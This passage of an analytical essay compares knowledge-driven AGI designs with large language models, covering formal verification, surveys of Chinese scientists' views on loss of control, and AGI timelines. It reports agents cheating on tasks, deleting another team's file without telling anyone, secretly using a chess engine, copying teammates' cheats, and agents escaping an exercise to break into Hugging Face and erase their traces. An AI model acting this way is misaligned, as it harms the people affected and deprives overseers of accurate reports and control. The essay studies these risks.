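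Model checkers avoid some of this by merging states. A scout's location may not affect whether it obeys the player, so a designer could leave out the map and check the rules for obedience without it. Someone then has to show that the map makes no difference.

Learning is harder to deal with because a proof covers only the rules that the checker examined, so an agent that adds a rule needs another proof. Designers could keep the rules for stopping in a small part of the program that the agent can't alter, as Lenat did with Eurisko, and then prove that this part always works. That seems the most practical use of model checking for a general agent, though it wouldn't show whether the agent's values are good.

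The proof covers only what the robot believes, as with the car that confused pedestrians with red lights. If the network that processes sound misses 2 out of 100 orders, the robot will miss those 2 orders with or without the proof. Engineers still need trials, despite their limits, to find out how often this happens.

### What a guarantee about the world needs

Dalrymple and colleagues give the most careful account of what would close that gap. The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Steve Omohundro. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee, which requires three things:

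- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including whatever people are unsure about.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can check.

For a robot that irons, the world model would cover how hot the iron gets, how fast cotton burns and how quickly a child can cross the kitchen. The specification might require that the chance of burning someone stays below one in a million per year. The verifier would have to prove that the robot's behavior meets that limit. If the child's speed is unknown, the world model can use a worst-case speed. The robot might then iron only when the kitchen door is locked, which would be safe but slightly inconvenient.

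The world model and the specification resemble the U and V of Zhu's CUV framework. The framework has no counterpart to the verifier, and BIGAI has so far given no figure for how often its agent may fail. A value function has to cover everything the owner cares about, while the specification only has to rule out unacceptable results, such as burns. However, the specification doesn't protect anything its writers forgot to include.

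Dalrymple and colleagues' guarantee applies to the agent together with the hardware and software around it, so the agent itself doesn't have to be interpretable. A large model could propose a plan for a task such as ironing, and a separate program could block the plan unless it comes with a valid proof. If this worked, people could get a guarantee for a system whose main part they don't understand.

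One objection is that the world model is too hard to build, because it has to include every effect that matters to the specification. Engineers can probably do this for a robot arm behind a fence, but a general agent talks to people, and its words may lead them to do things nobody foresaw. The proof holds only relative to the model, so it doesn't cover effects the model omits, which is the same weakness as in a causal diagram that leaves out the home network.

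Writing the safety specification is also hard, because "harm" and "causation" are not easy to formalize in general, Dalrymple and colleagues say, although theoretical proposals exist. They answer that better theory has made other kinds of engineering safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate later fell below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison is encouraging, but an AGI would make plans, unlike a bridge, and the load of a train is much easier to describe than human behavior, such as what a guest will do in somebody's kitchen.

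### Proofs written by large models

Formally verifying software has become much easier since 2024. Proofs used to take experts years, and the one for the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a project with the company Theorem, its large model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

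EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs of a limited property. Claude proved that 239 small programs for fuzz testing end normally, without a crash or a memory error, for any input under 64 megabytes. Fuzz testing tries to make software crash by feeding it large numbers of odd inputs, but these are only a sample, whereas the proofs cover every input up to the size limit. The proofs assume a mathematical model of the chip and of the Linux operating system.

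Claude can write such a proof even though people can't read its weights. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that this doesn't matter because a small proof-checking program rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again. When proofs are checked this way, the hard part becomes specifying what to prove.

This changes the comparison between the two kinds of design. A large model could write rules for how a robot handles stop orders, along with a proof that they work. People could read and check those rules even though they can't read the model that wrote them. The rules would be as trustworthy as rules a BIGAI engineer wrote by hand, and possibly more so, since hand-written rules usually come without a proof.

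None of these proofs concerns Claude's behavior. Unlike "the program doesn't crash," "the agent doesn't mislead its owner" does not yet have an exact meaning that a checker could use. Most of the evidence about how large models behave still comes from tests.

### How often large models cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test gives 20 models the same 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which each one cheated. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

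| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. For Claude Opus 5.5, the range of uncertainty runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so a gap of a few points means little, but the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be chance. All these systems are large models, yet one cheats almost 80 times as often as another, so knowing that a system is a large model does little to predict how often it will cheat. Its training and its developer's priorities probably matter a great deal. The figures don't show whether a knowledge-driven agent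 of the same ability would cheat even less.

A model's score on one test is also a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere. Claude Opus 5 tried to attack an outsider in only 1 percent of the simulated cybersecurity runs by Järviniemi and colleagues, but it cheated in 14.1 percent of Gray Swan's. Google's newest models were among the strongest on another Gray Swan test, which hides hostile instructions in material the agent reads. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the evaluator METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at one early set of programming tasks.

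Some of this variation comes from unclear rules. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that it was being tested on its "ability to play chess" against a top chess program. Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games and won 19. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, and Astra played five games without the engine and lost. The change is too large to be luck, but five games without cheating are consistent with a cheating rate of up to 45 percent.

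People also miss some of the cheating. The UK's AISI uses another large model to read records of what agents did and flag any step that broke the rules. This monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats its figures for cheating as lower limits.

Agents may behave quite differently in groups than they do alone. In experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had succeeded, 94 percent copied it. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. A low rate of cheating by one agent tested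 alone is therefore weak evidence about how a thousand such agents would behave when sharing their work, and this would also apply to agents like Tong Tong.

### Weak agents look safe

Tong Tong would probably score close to zero on Gray Swan's test. She is a small child in a simulated town and can't free up space on a company's servers, so she couldn't delete somebody else's file to do it. Her score would not be evidence of how a stronger agent of the same design would behave.

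To cheat, an agent has to find a loophole and then use it. Suppose a weak agent finds the loophole in 2 percent of runs and uses it every time, while a strong one finds it in 90 percent of runs and uses it in 5 percent of those.

- Weak agent: 0.02 × 1 = 2 percent
- Strong agent: 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5 percent

The weak agent would cheat in 90 percent of runs if its designers made it as good at finding loopholes as the strong agent. It looks twice as safe only because it is worse at finding them. A readable design does not prevent cheating. One of Eurisko's rules was short and explicit, yet it cheated by claiming undeserved credit.

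But more capable models don't always cheat more. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available, and they cheat much less than many weaker ones. So nobody can correct for ability by adding a few points to Tong Tong's score. As with the two shirt-folding robots, a fair comparison needs agents of equal ability.

A simulated house would be a good setting for a first test, since Tong Tong already operates in one. Researchers would choose knowledge-driven agents and agents built on large models that complete the same household tasks about equally often. They would then add situations that could lead an agent to misbehave: a score it can raise without doing the work, damage it can hide, a stranger who gives it orders, and an owner who tells it to stop halfway through a task. In separate runs, they would instruct each agent to misbehave in these situations to check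 that it can, since good behavior wouldn't count as restraint in an agent that is unable to misbehave.

A test would need roughly 800 independent trials of each agent to have an 80 percent chance of telling a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 3 percent. It would also need several agents of each kind, preferably from different developers, because Gray Swan's results show that comparing Tong Tong only with Gemini 3.8 Flash could lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing her only with GPT-6.2 Astra.

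The Tong Test paper reports no scores and Gray Swan's tracker covers only large models, so neither makes this comparison. A first result would hold only for agents with roughly the abilities of a young child, so the researchers would have to repeat the experiment as both kinds of agent improved to see whether the gap between them grew, closed or reversed.

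## What proponents say about loss of control and when they expect AGI

Companies are building stronger large models without waiting for a fair comparison of the two kinds of agent. The scientists who favor other designs disagree widely about whether large models could become capable enough to escape control, and several of them have warned about loss of control for years. A scientist who thinks that scaling can't produce AGI might conclude that large models will never be that capable. Shen reported in *Wenhui Bao* in May 2023 that many technical experts reasoned this way. They saw ChatGPT as a "high-tech parrot" and didn't consider the situation critical, because large models hadn't touched the underlying logic of cognition.

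### Zhu Songchun on doomsday talk

In the autumn of 2017, Zhu complained that people kept bringing out a physicist, presumably Stephen Hawking, to predict the end of humanity, even though he had worked on black holes in the 1970s and had never studied AI. Zhu also mocked a radio program he had heard, whose hosts said that two computers at Facebook had invented their own language and were about to become a superintelligence, and that humanity's last hope was to pull the plug. He concluded that most people who write or promote such stories basically don't understand AI.

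The radio story deserved mockery, but mocking a bad argument for a danger is different from denying the danger. Zhu addressed the underlying worry at a closed meeting of DARPA, the American military's research agency, where professors from several fields were discussing whether robots might threaten human survival. He told them that the ancient Chinese had already worked this out in the character 德, "virtue". In his reading, the left side shows a crossroads, where someone has to choose. The right side shows ten eyes, for the people watching, above the heart that makes the choice. He argued that a robot should likewise imagine an action before taking it, predict how people would react, and go ahead only if they would approve.

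Zhu's proposal depends on the robot expecting people to see what it does. If the robot scorches a shirt and expects nobody to look behind the sofa, it can hide the shirt there without expecting disapproval. Zhu could change the rule so that the robot bases its decisions on what people would think if they knew everything. That would be better, but the robot would then have to follow the rule when nobody could check.

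Zhu seems to have said little in public since then about extinction or about losing control of large models. In March 2024, he told reporters in Beijing that he believed China could find a route that lets general AI "develop safely" and benefit humanity, according to the news site Huanqiu (2024). When Stuart Russell asked him about keeping agents in check, he gave the answer about the "cage". His institute, BIGAI, does work on safety. It reports that its platform for attacking large models was used in a 2024 security exercise by the Ministry of Public Security, and that its safety laboratory studies legal rules for the behavior of humanoid robots.

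None of this shows that Zhu thinks large models can't escape control. Silence from Chinese experts is also hard to interpret. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that prominent experts in China generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines in public but have a good deal of freedom where the leadership has no settled view.

### Who profits from talk of AGI

Zhu has said much more about the motives of people who promote AGI. In his January 2025 interview with Yuan, he described a "U.S.-dominated narrative" that other countries can't overcome the barriers of data, computing power and chips. In his view, this narrative raises American technology companies' share prices and draws foreign capital to the United States. He was talking about confidence and investment, and didn't mention when AGI might arrive.

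He came closer to that subject in March 2026, when he told Tian Wei of the state broadcaster CGTN that most company people who talk about AGI haven't researched it deeply and use the term to raise money and attract attention (Geopolitechs, *What is AGI*). In July 2026 he appeared at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference for the first time since 2019. Tencent Technology (2026) ran its interview with him under a headline warning that "faith in Musk" should not lead China's AI industry astray.

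Zhu has a point about incentives, and it also applies to his own side. In the same remarks to Huanqiu, he called general AI the commanding heights of global technological competition. BIGAI's brochure advertises a group of companies built around its technology. One has raised more than a billion yuan, and another has raised more than 100 million at a valuation of 1.5 billion. The brochure also invites partners to help create the next technology giant with a trillion in market value.

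The chief executive of Hugging Face shares Zhu's suspicion. Even after OpenAI's agents broke into his company, he still thought that people exaggerate the danger. According to the writer Fang Shimin (2026), he compared AI developers who warn about AI to air-conditioner salesmen who talk about global warming. Developers can have a commercial motive and still be right, however, so judging the danger requires looking at what the models can do.

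### Zhang Bo and the control already lost

Zhang Bo was more direct in a 2022 speech in Wuzhen, which *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* translates. He said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines' intelligence approached or passed their own, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary."

Zhang meant that neural networks behave unreliably, not that machines refuse orders. "Controllable" has several meanings in Chinese, and reliability is one of them. A washing machine that sometimes overheats for no known reason is out of control in this sense, even though its owner can unplug it. Zhang thought fraud using faked video and audio was already a serious danger, but at the time he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons.

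On other occasions Zhang has warned about loss of control in the stronger sense. He thinks people won't be able to control machines that become smarter than they are, and wants people to restrict such machines. He also expects "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". The essay's author suggests that "subjective consciousness" here probably means lasting goals, strategic planning and an understanding of its own situation, rather than feelings.

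Zhang doesn't exempt third-generation AI from his warning about machines that surpass us. If he means it literally, combining knowledge with data might make a machine more reliable, but it wouldn't keep people in control of one smarter than them. His practical advice doesn't depend on the design either. To prevent accidents, he recommends rigorous evaluation, supervision of research, development and use from start to finish, and remedies prepared in advance.

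Zhang Bo is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua's AI institute and sells security for AI systems, so he has some incentive to stress their weaknesses. RealAI detects AI-generated content and looks for security flaws in large models. It told Shen in 2023 that a few doctored images had been enough to make an image model from Meta fail. Zhang Weiqiang, who heads its governance institute, counted large models as second-generation AI. The business may help explain why Zhang Bo talks so much about unreliable networks, but it is a weaker explanation for his warnings about superhuman machines, because detecting fake videos is no defense against them.

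### Two critics who signed the call for a pause

Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun both look to the brain for ways to build general AI, and both signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause on models stronger than GPT-4.

Zeng signed even though he didn't think such models understood anything. He told Shen that they only appear intelligent, and that because they have no concept of "I", they can't put themselves in another person's place or feel empathy. But he also said that the challenge from AI might be more urgent than climate change. His examples were false information that destroys trust, and people who hand responsibility to a tool that can't bear any. A tool can cause both problems without understanding what it is doing, so his low opinion of large models gave him no reason to worry less.

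Some readers took the letter as an attack on AI research. The June 2023 statement *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* defended both the letter and the international Statement on AI Risk as attempts to find a path to steady, healthy development.

Zeng's more recent warnings are about superintelligence, which he defines as AI that surpasses people in every respect. *People's Daily* (2026) printed a conversation with him about it in January, and excerpts appeared in English the next month as Zeng (2026), in *Superintelligence development*. He argues that even a small mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and human values could become catastrophic, because its abilities would amplify the mismatch. He also expects that training on human feedback, the usual way to give large models values, will probably fail for such a system. Presumably this is because people can't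 sensibly rate a plan they don't understand.

Zeng therefore wants safety built into a superintelligence's "genes" and hopes for a machine that is moral from within. This resembles Zhu's premise about built-in values, but Zeng presents it as an ideal and recommends slowing down until the foundations are in place. The self-awareness that worries him in a superintelligence is also an early step on his own path to moral AI, so that path doesn't avoid the danger he describes. At the World Peace Forum in July 2026, he said the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction has always existed, according to Guancha.

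Huang is a professor at Peking University and chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which built one of China's first large language models. In 2015 he wrote that nothing fundamental prevents people from building a machine that matches or surpasses the brain by imitating it. He was hopeful about the result, but said it remained to be seen whether people would meet "angels or devils".

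Six years later he was one of seven researchers who discussed the dangers in detail in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). They trace the dangers to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that nobody can control. They recommend making models interpretable, strictly limiting an AGI's basic values, and giving it human values. Zhu's argument includes nearly the same elements, but he presents them as advantages his design already has, whereas Liu and colleagues treat them as work that people still have to do on a dangerous technology.

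Huang has since moved away from supporting a pause, though he apparently still supports the letter. Asked in 2025 whether work on capability conflicts with work on safety, he answered that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* adds that his academy has not produced much safety research.

### Zhang Yaqin and Andrew Yao

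Zhang Yaqin, the former president of Baidu, now at Tsinghua, accepts in *人工智能发展的一些观点* (2024) that large models improve with size, and he expects them to remain the main route for ten years. But he also calls for new algorithms that are a hundred times more efficient, with world models and better memory. He thinks these might displace the transformer, the network design behind most language models, within five years.

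His two red lines are that no AI system should copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help, and that none should take actions that improperly increase its own power. Neither rule mentions AGI or depends on a system's design, so a knowledge-driven agent that rewrote its own program without permission would break the first rule, as would a large model that did the same.

In another text from 2024, published by 清华大学智能产业研究院, the Tsinghua institute he founded, Zhang Yaqin compares the existential risk from large models to that of nuclear weapons and pandemics. He wants governments to register systems above certain ability levels, including copies of open-source ones. He also wants any system that crosses a red line to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. Shutting down every copy would be hard after thousands of people had downloaded the system, which may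 be why he wants registration first.

In October 2023, he founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) covers the fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026. The participants' statement deals mostly with misuse. They expected attackers with very limited resources to gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year. They wanted the damage from cyberattacks to serve as a warning about later risks, including loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems.

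Yao, by contrast, worries about loss of control without betting against scaling. He is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025, he said that the AGI era was arriving faster than expected and that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). For example, programmers can prove that a sorting program puts every possible list in order, but nobody can prove that a large model will always follow instructions. The same is true of Tong Tong, since she contains neural networks and BIGAI has published no such proof. Yao's complaint is therefore an argument for guarantees, which a readable design would still have to supply.

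### When they expect AGI

Estimates of when AGI will arrive are hard to compare because people mean different things by it. The translators of Yuan's interview note that Chinese writers mostly use 通用人工智能, the usual term for AGI, to mean broadly capable AI, not necessarily AI that resembles human thinking.

| Who | When they said it | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun | 2024 | AI that can do anything people can, but much faster | About 2044 |
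| Zhang Yaqin | June 2024 | AGI that passes a "new Turing test" | 2039 to 2044 |
| Andrew Yao | July 2025 | The AGI era | Sooner than expected |
| Expert panel | April and May 2026 | AI that beats most professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 (median) |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal) |

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds that Huang's forecasts have stayed near 2045 since 2015. Zhang Yaqin expects AI that handles language, images and sound within five years, AI that acts in the physical world within ten, and AI connected to living bodies within twenty. His dates are rough, since in the other text from 2024 he said ten or even twenty years.

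The expert panel comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its milestone is AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile, and its date assumes this happens before 2100. The median for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, was 2047. Huang and Zhang Yaqin therefore expect general AI slightly earlier than these panels expect a comparable milestone. Neither treats AGI as remote, though they made their forecasts two years before the panels did, and before most of the progress of 2026.

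OpenAI's date, from *Research acceleration* (September 2026), is a target the company set for itself. The milestone is also narrower than AGI, since an automated AI researcher wouldn't need to be able to practice law or run a kitchen. It could still be important for safety, because a system that does AI research can help build its successors.

Neither Zhang Bo nor Zhu seems to have given a date for AGI. Zhu told Yuan that it is a misconception to equate general AI with big data, big computing and large models. When an audience member asked Zhu in September 2017 how soon the separate fields of AI would unite into one science, he answered with two Chinese sayings. One is about a rider who sees a mountain nearby but rides his horse to death before reaching it, and the other is about something that seems as far away as the horizon but is right in front of you. He added that he could perhaps count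 on one hand the people working on the problem.

Yet in March 2026, he told CGTN that "Tongtong is really the first AGI agent", according to Geopolitechs. He described AGI as a large mathematical space in which an agent grows. Tong Tong began in a small room with toys on a table, then moved to an apartment, gained grandparents and a little brother, and went to kindergarten. By this definition, AGI has already existed for some time, at the level of a young child.

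Zhu defines AGI by what kind of system an agent is, while the dates in the table are based on how much a system can do. Both uses of the term are legitimate, but they shouldn't be mixed. If Tong Tong counts as AGI and the best large models don't, then knowing whether a system is AGI gives very little idea of whether it could do serious harm.

### What large models have done since 2023

In 2023 Ma, Zhang and Zhu published the paper *Brain in a Vat*, whose subtitle refers to "missing pieces" on the way from language models to AGI. The title comes from a philosophical thought experiment about a brain that floats in a tank and gets all its signals from a computer. Zhu gave Yuan a version of the argument in 2025, saying that a general AI must find its own tasks, decide by its own values, and complete unlimited tasks instead of a fixed list.

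Large models have made the most progress on unlimited tasks. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* how Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the 23rd. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this statement since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number computed from a square table of numbers. Each way of picking one number from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 quintillion of them.

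The determinant of the same table has just as many products, though some are subtracted, and a well-known shortcut finds it in a few thousand steps. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. No proof existed before these, so they could not have been copied from the internet and are very hard to reconcile with the idea of a parrot.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to what Zhu means by new tasks. It puts an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the AI has to work out the rules and the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve all the environments when the test came out in March 2026, while leading models scored below 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain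 Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The gap between those scores shows how much the surrounding software matters, but even the lower score would have seemed unlikely in March.

These models have also begun to control simulated bodies, though less impressively. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models a simulated humanoid body and ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That failure rate would be too high for a household robot, so Zhu's criticism still has some force where bodies are concerned.

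The results provide less evidence about Zhu's other two requirements. Working out a game's hidden goal is different from deciding what is worth doing. Values are hard to test as he describes them, because he contrasts deciding by values with being driven by data, and a large model learns whatever values it has from data. Someone could accept all the evidence from 2026 and still say that large models aren't AGI in his sense, but the claim that they are missing something would then no longer predict much about what they can't do.

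### A break-in without AGI

Suppose an AI agent is very good at breaking into computers but can't fold a shirt, has no values of its own and never sets its own tasks. It fails every one of Zhu's requirements, but if it copies itself to machines around the world, people may still be unable to stop it.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, shows how far existing agents can go in this direction. OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity exercise and attacked the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 joined the attack. According to He Tao of the financial news service Yicai (2026), the agents gained control of some of Hugging Face's working servers and read sensitive internal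 information.

METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. An ordinary goal was enough, as with the robot that shut the laundry-room door. The agents also needed programming skill, the ability to follow a plan over many steps, and some way to cooperate. Large models have all of these, with or without a cognitive architecture.

People stopped the attack after they learned of it, so the incident was not a permanent loss of control. But Fang writes that OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until Hugging Face reported it, because the agents had deleted the traces of what they had done.

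Other companies have had similar problems. According to He Tao, Google has admitted that its Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a test in May 2026. In late September, OpenAI paused the training of its newest model after an agent got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. *Science and Technology Daily* (2026) covered the pause under a headline that referred to frequent "loss of control" incidents and asked whether AI development should slow down.

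In his essay, Fang dismisses superintelligence and considers the idea that AI will wipe out humanity science fiction, because he thinks current AI has no real intelligence. But he also says that an AI that escapes control could cause a major disaster, and that this is becoming more likely because models can now program and companies want to use them to build better models with less and less human help. He argues that a program that changes itself without supervision could get out of hand, much as living things evolve without anyone in charge.

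His position is consistent, and the 2023 argument about parrots fails for the same reason. How much damage an agent can do depends on its skills, its access, and how closely people watch it. Whether the agent truly understood anything did not change what happened to the servers at Hugging Face.

### If large models get there first

Even if knowledge-driven designs turned out to be much safer, they could prevent an accident with a large model only if people used them instead, which is difficult if large models are years ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that large models capable of permanently escaping human control arrive in 2028 and an equally capable interpretable agent arrives in 2040. If each year in between carries a 1 percent chance of a permanent loss of control, the total risk over those 12 years is about 11 percent, and the safer design does not reduce it because it isn't available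 yet.

If extra funding brought the readable agent forward to 2036, the total would fall to about 8 percent. This would be a worthwhile gain, but it assumes that everyone would then switch. A company already earning money from a large model would need a strong reason to give it up, and greater readability has not been enough so far.

Zhu's best reply is that nobody knows which route will work. He told Yuan that there is no single path to general AI and that innovation shouldn't be confined to one approach. Research on other routes is then a worthwhile hedge, even if it probably won't be needed. Scaling might still stall for lack of data, electricity or money. A serious accident might also lead governments to ban models above a certain size, and an alternative that somebody had worked on for twenty years would then be very useful.

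The hedge is more valuable if parts of the research are useful before the whole design is ready. Designers can already use causal diagrams to find where a large model has an incentive to manipulate its users, and they can use model checkers to test the rules for a stop button for any kind of agent. These benefits don't depend on which route reaches AGI first.

But the research could also increase the danger. If a method for learning cause and effect makes an agent adapt faster, the companies that build large models can use it without the readable value function. They would get a more capable agent that is no easier to control. Someone who funds such work as a hedge should therefore give priority to the parts that help people oversee an agent over those that make it more capable.

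The label "safe by design" can also cover ordinary large models. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, calls for a shift from making AI safe to making safe AI. His laboratory's main model in this line of work is SafeWork-R1. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, the model's training doesn't obviously differ fundamentally from that of other leading language models.

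Slowing down large models would do more to change which kind of AGI arrives first than funding rival designs would, and Chinese officials may be growing more open to the reasons for slowing down. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted that month in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

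The essay makes it easier for Chinese scientists to talk about extinction in public, so political caution will be a weaker explanation for any who stay silent from now on. But the essay doesn't have the force of law, and the same government wants China to lead in AI.
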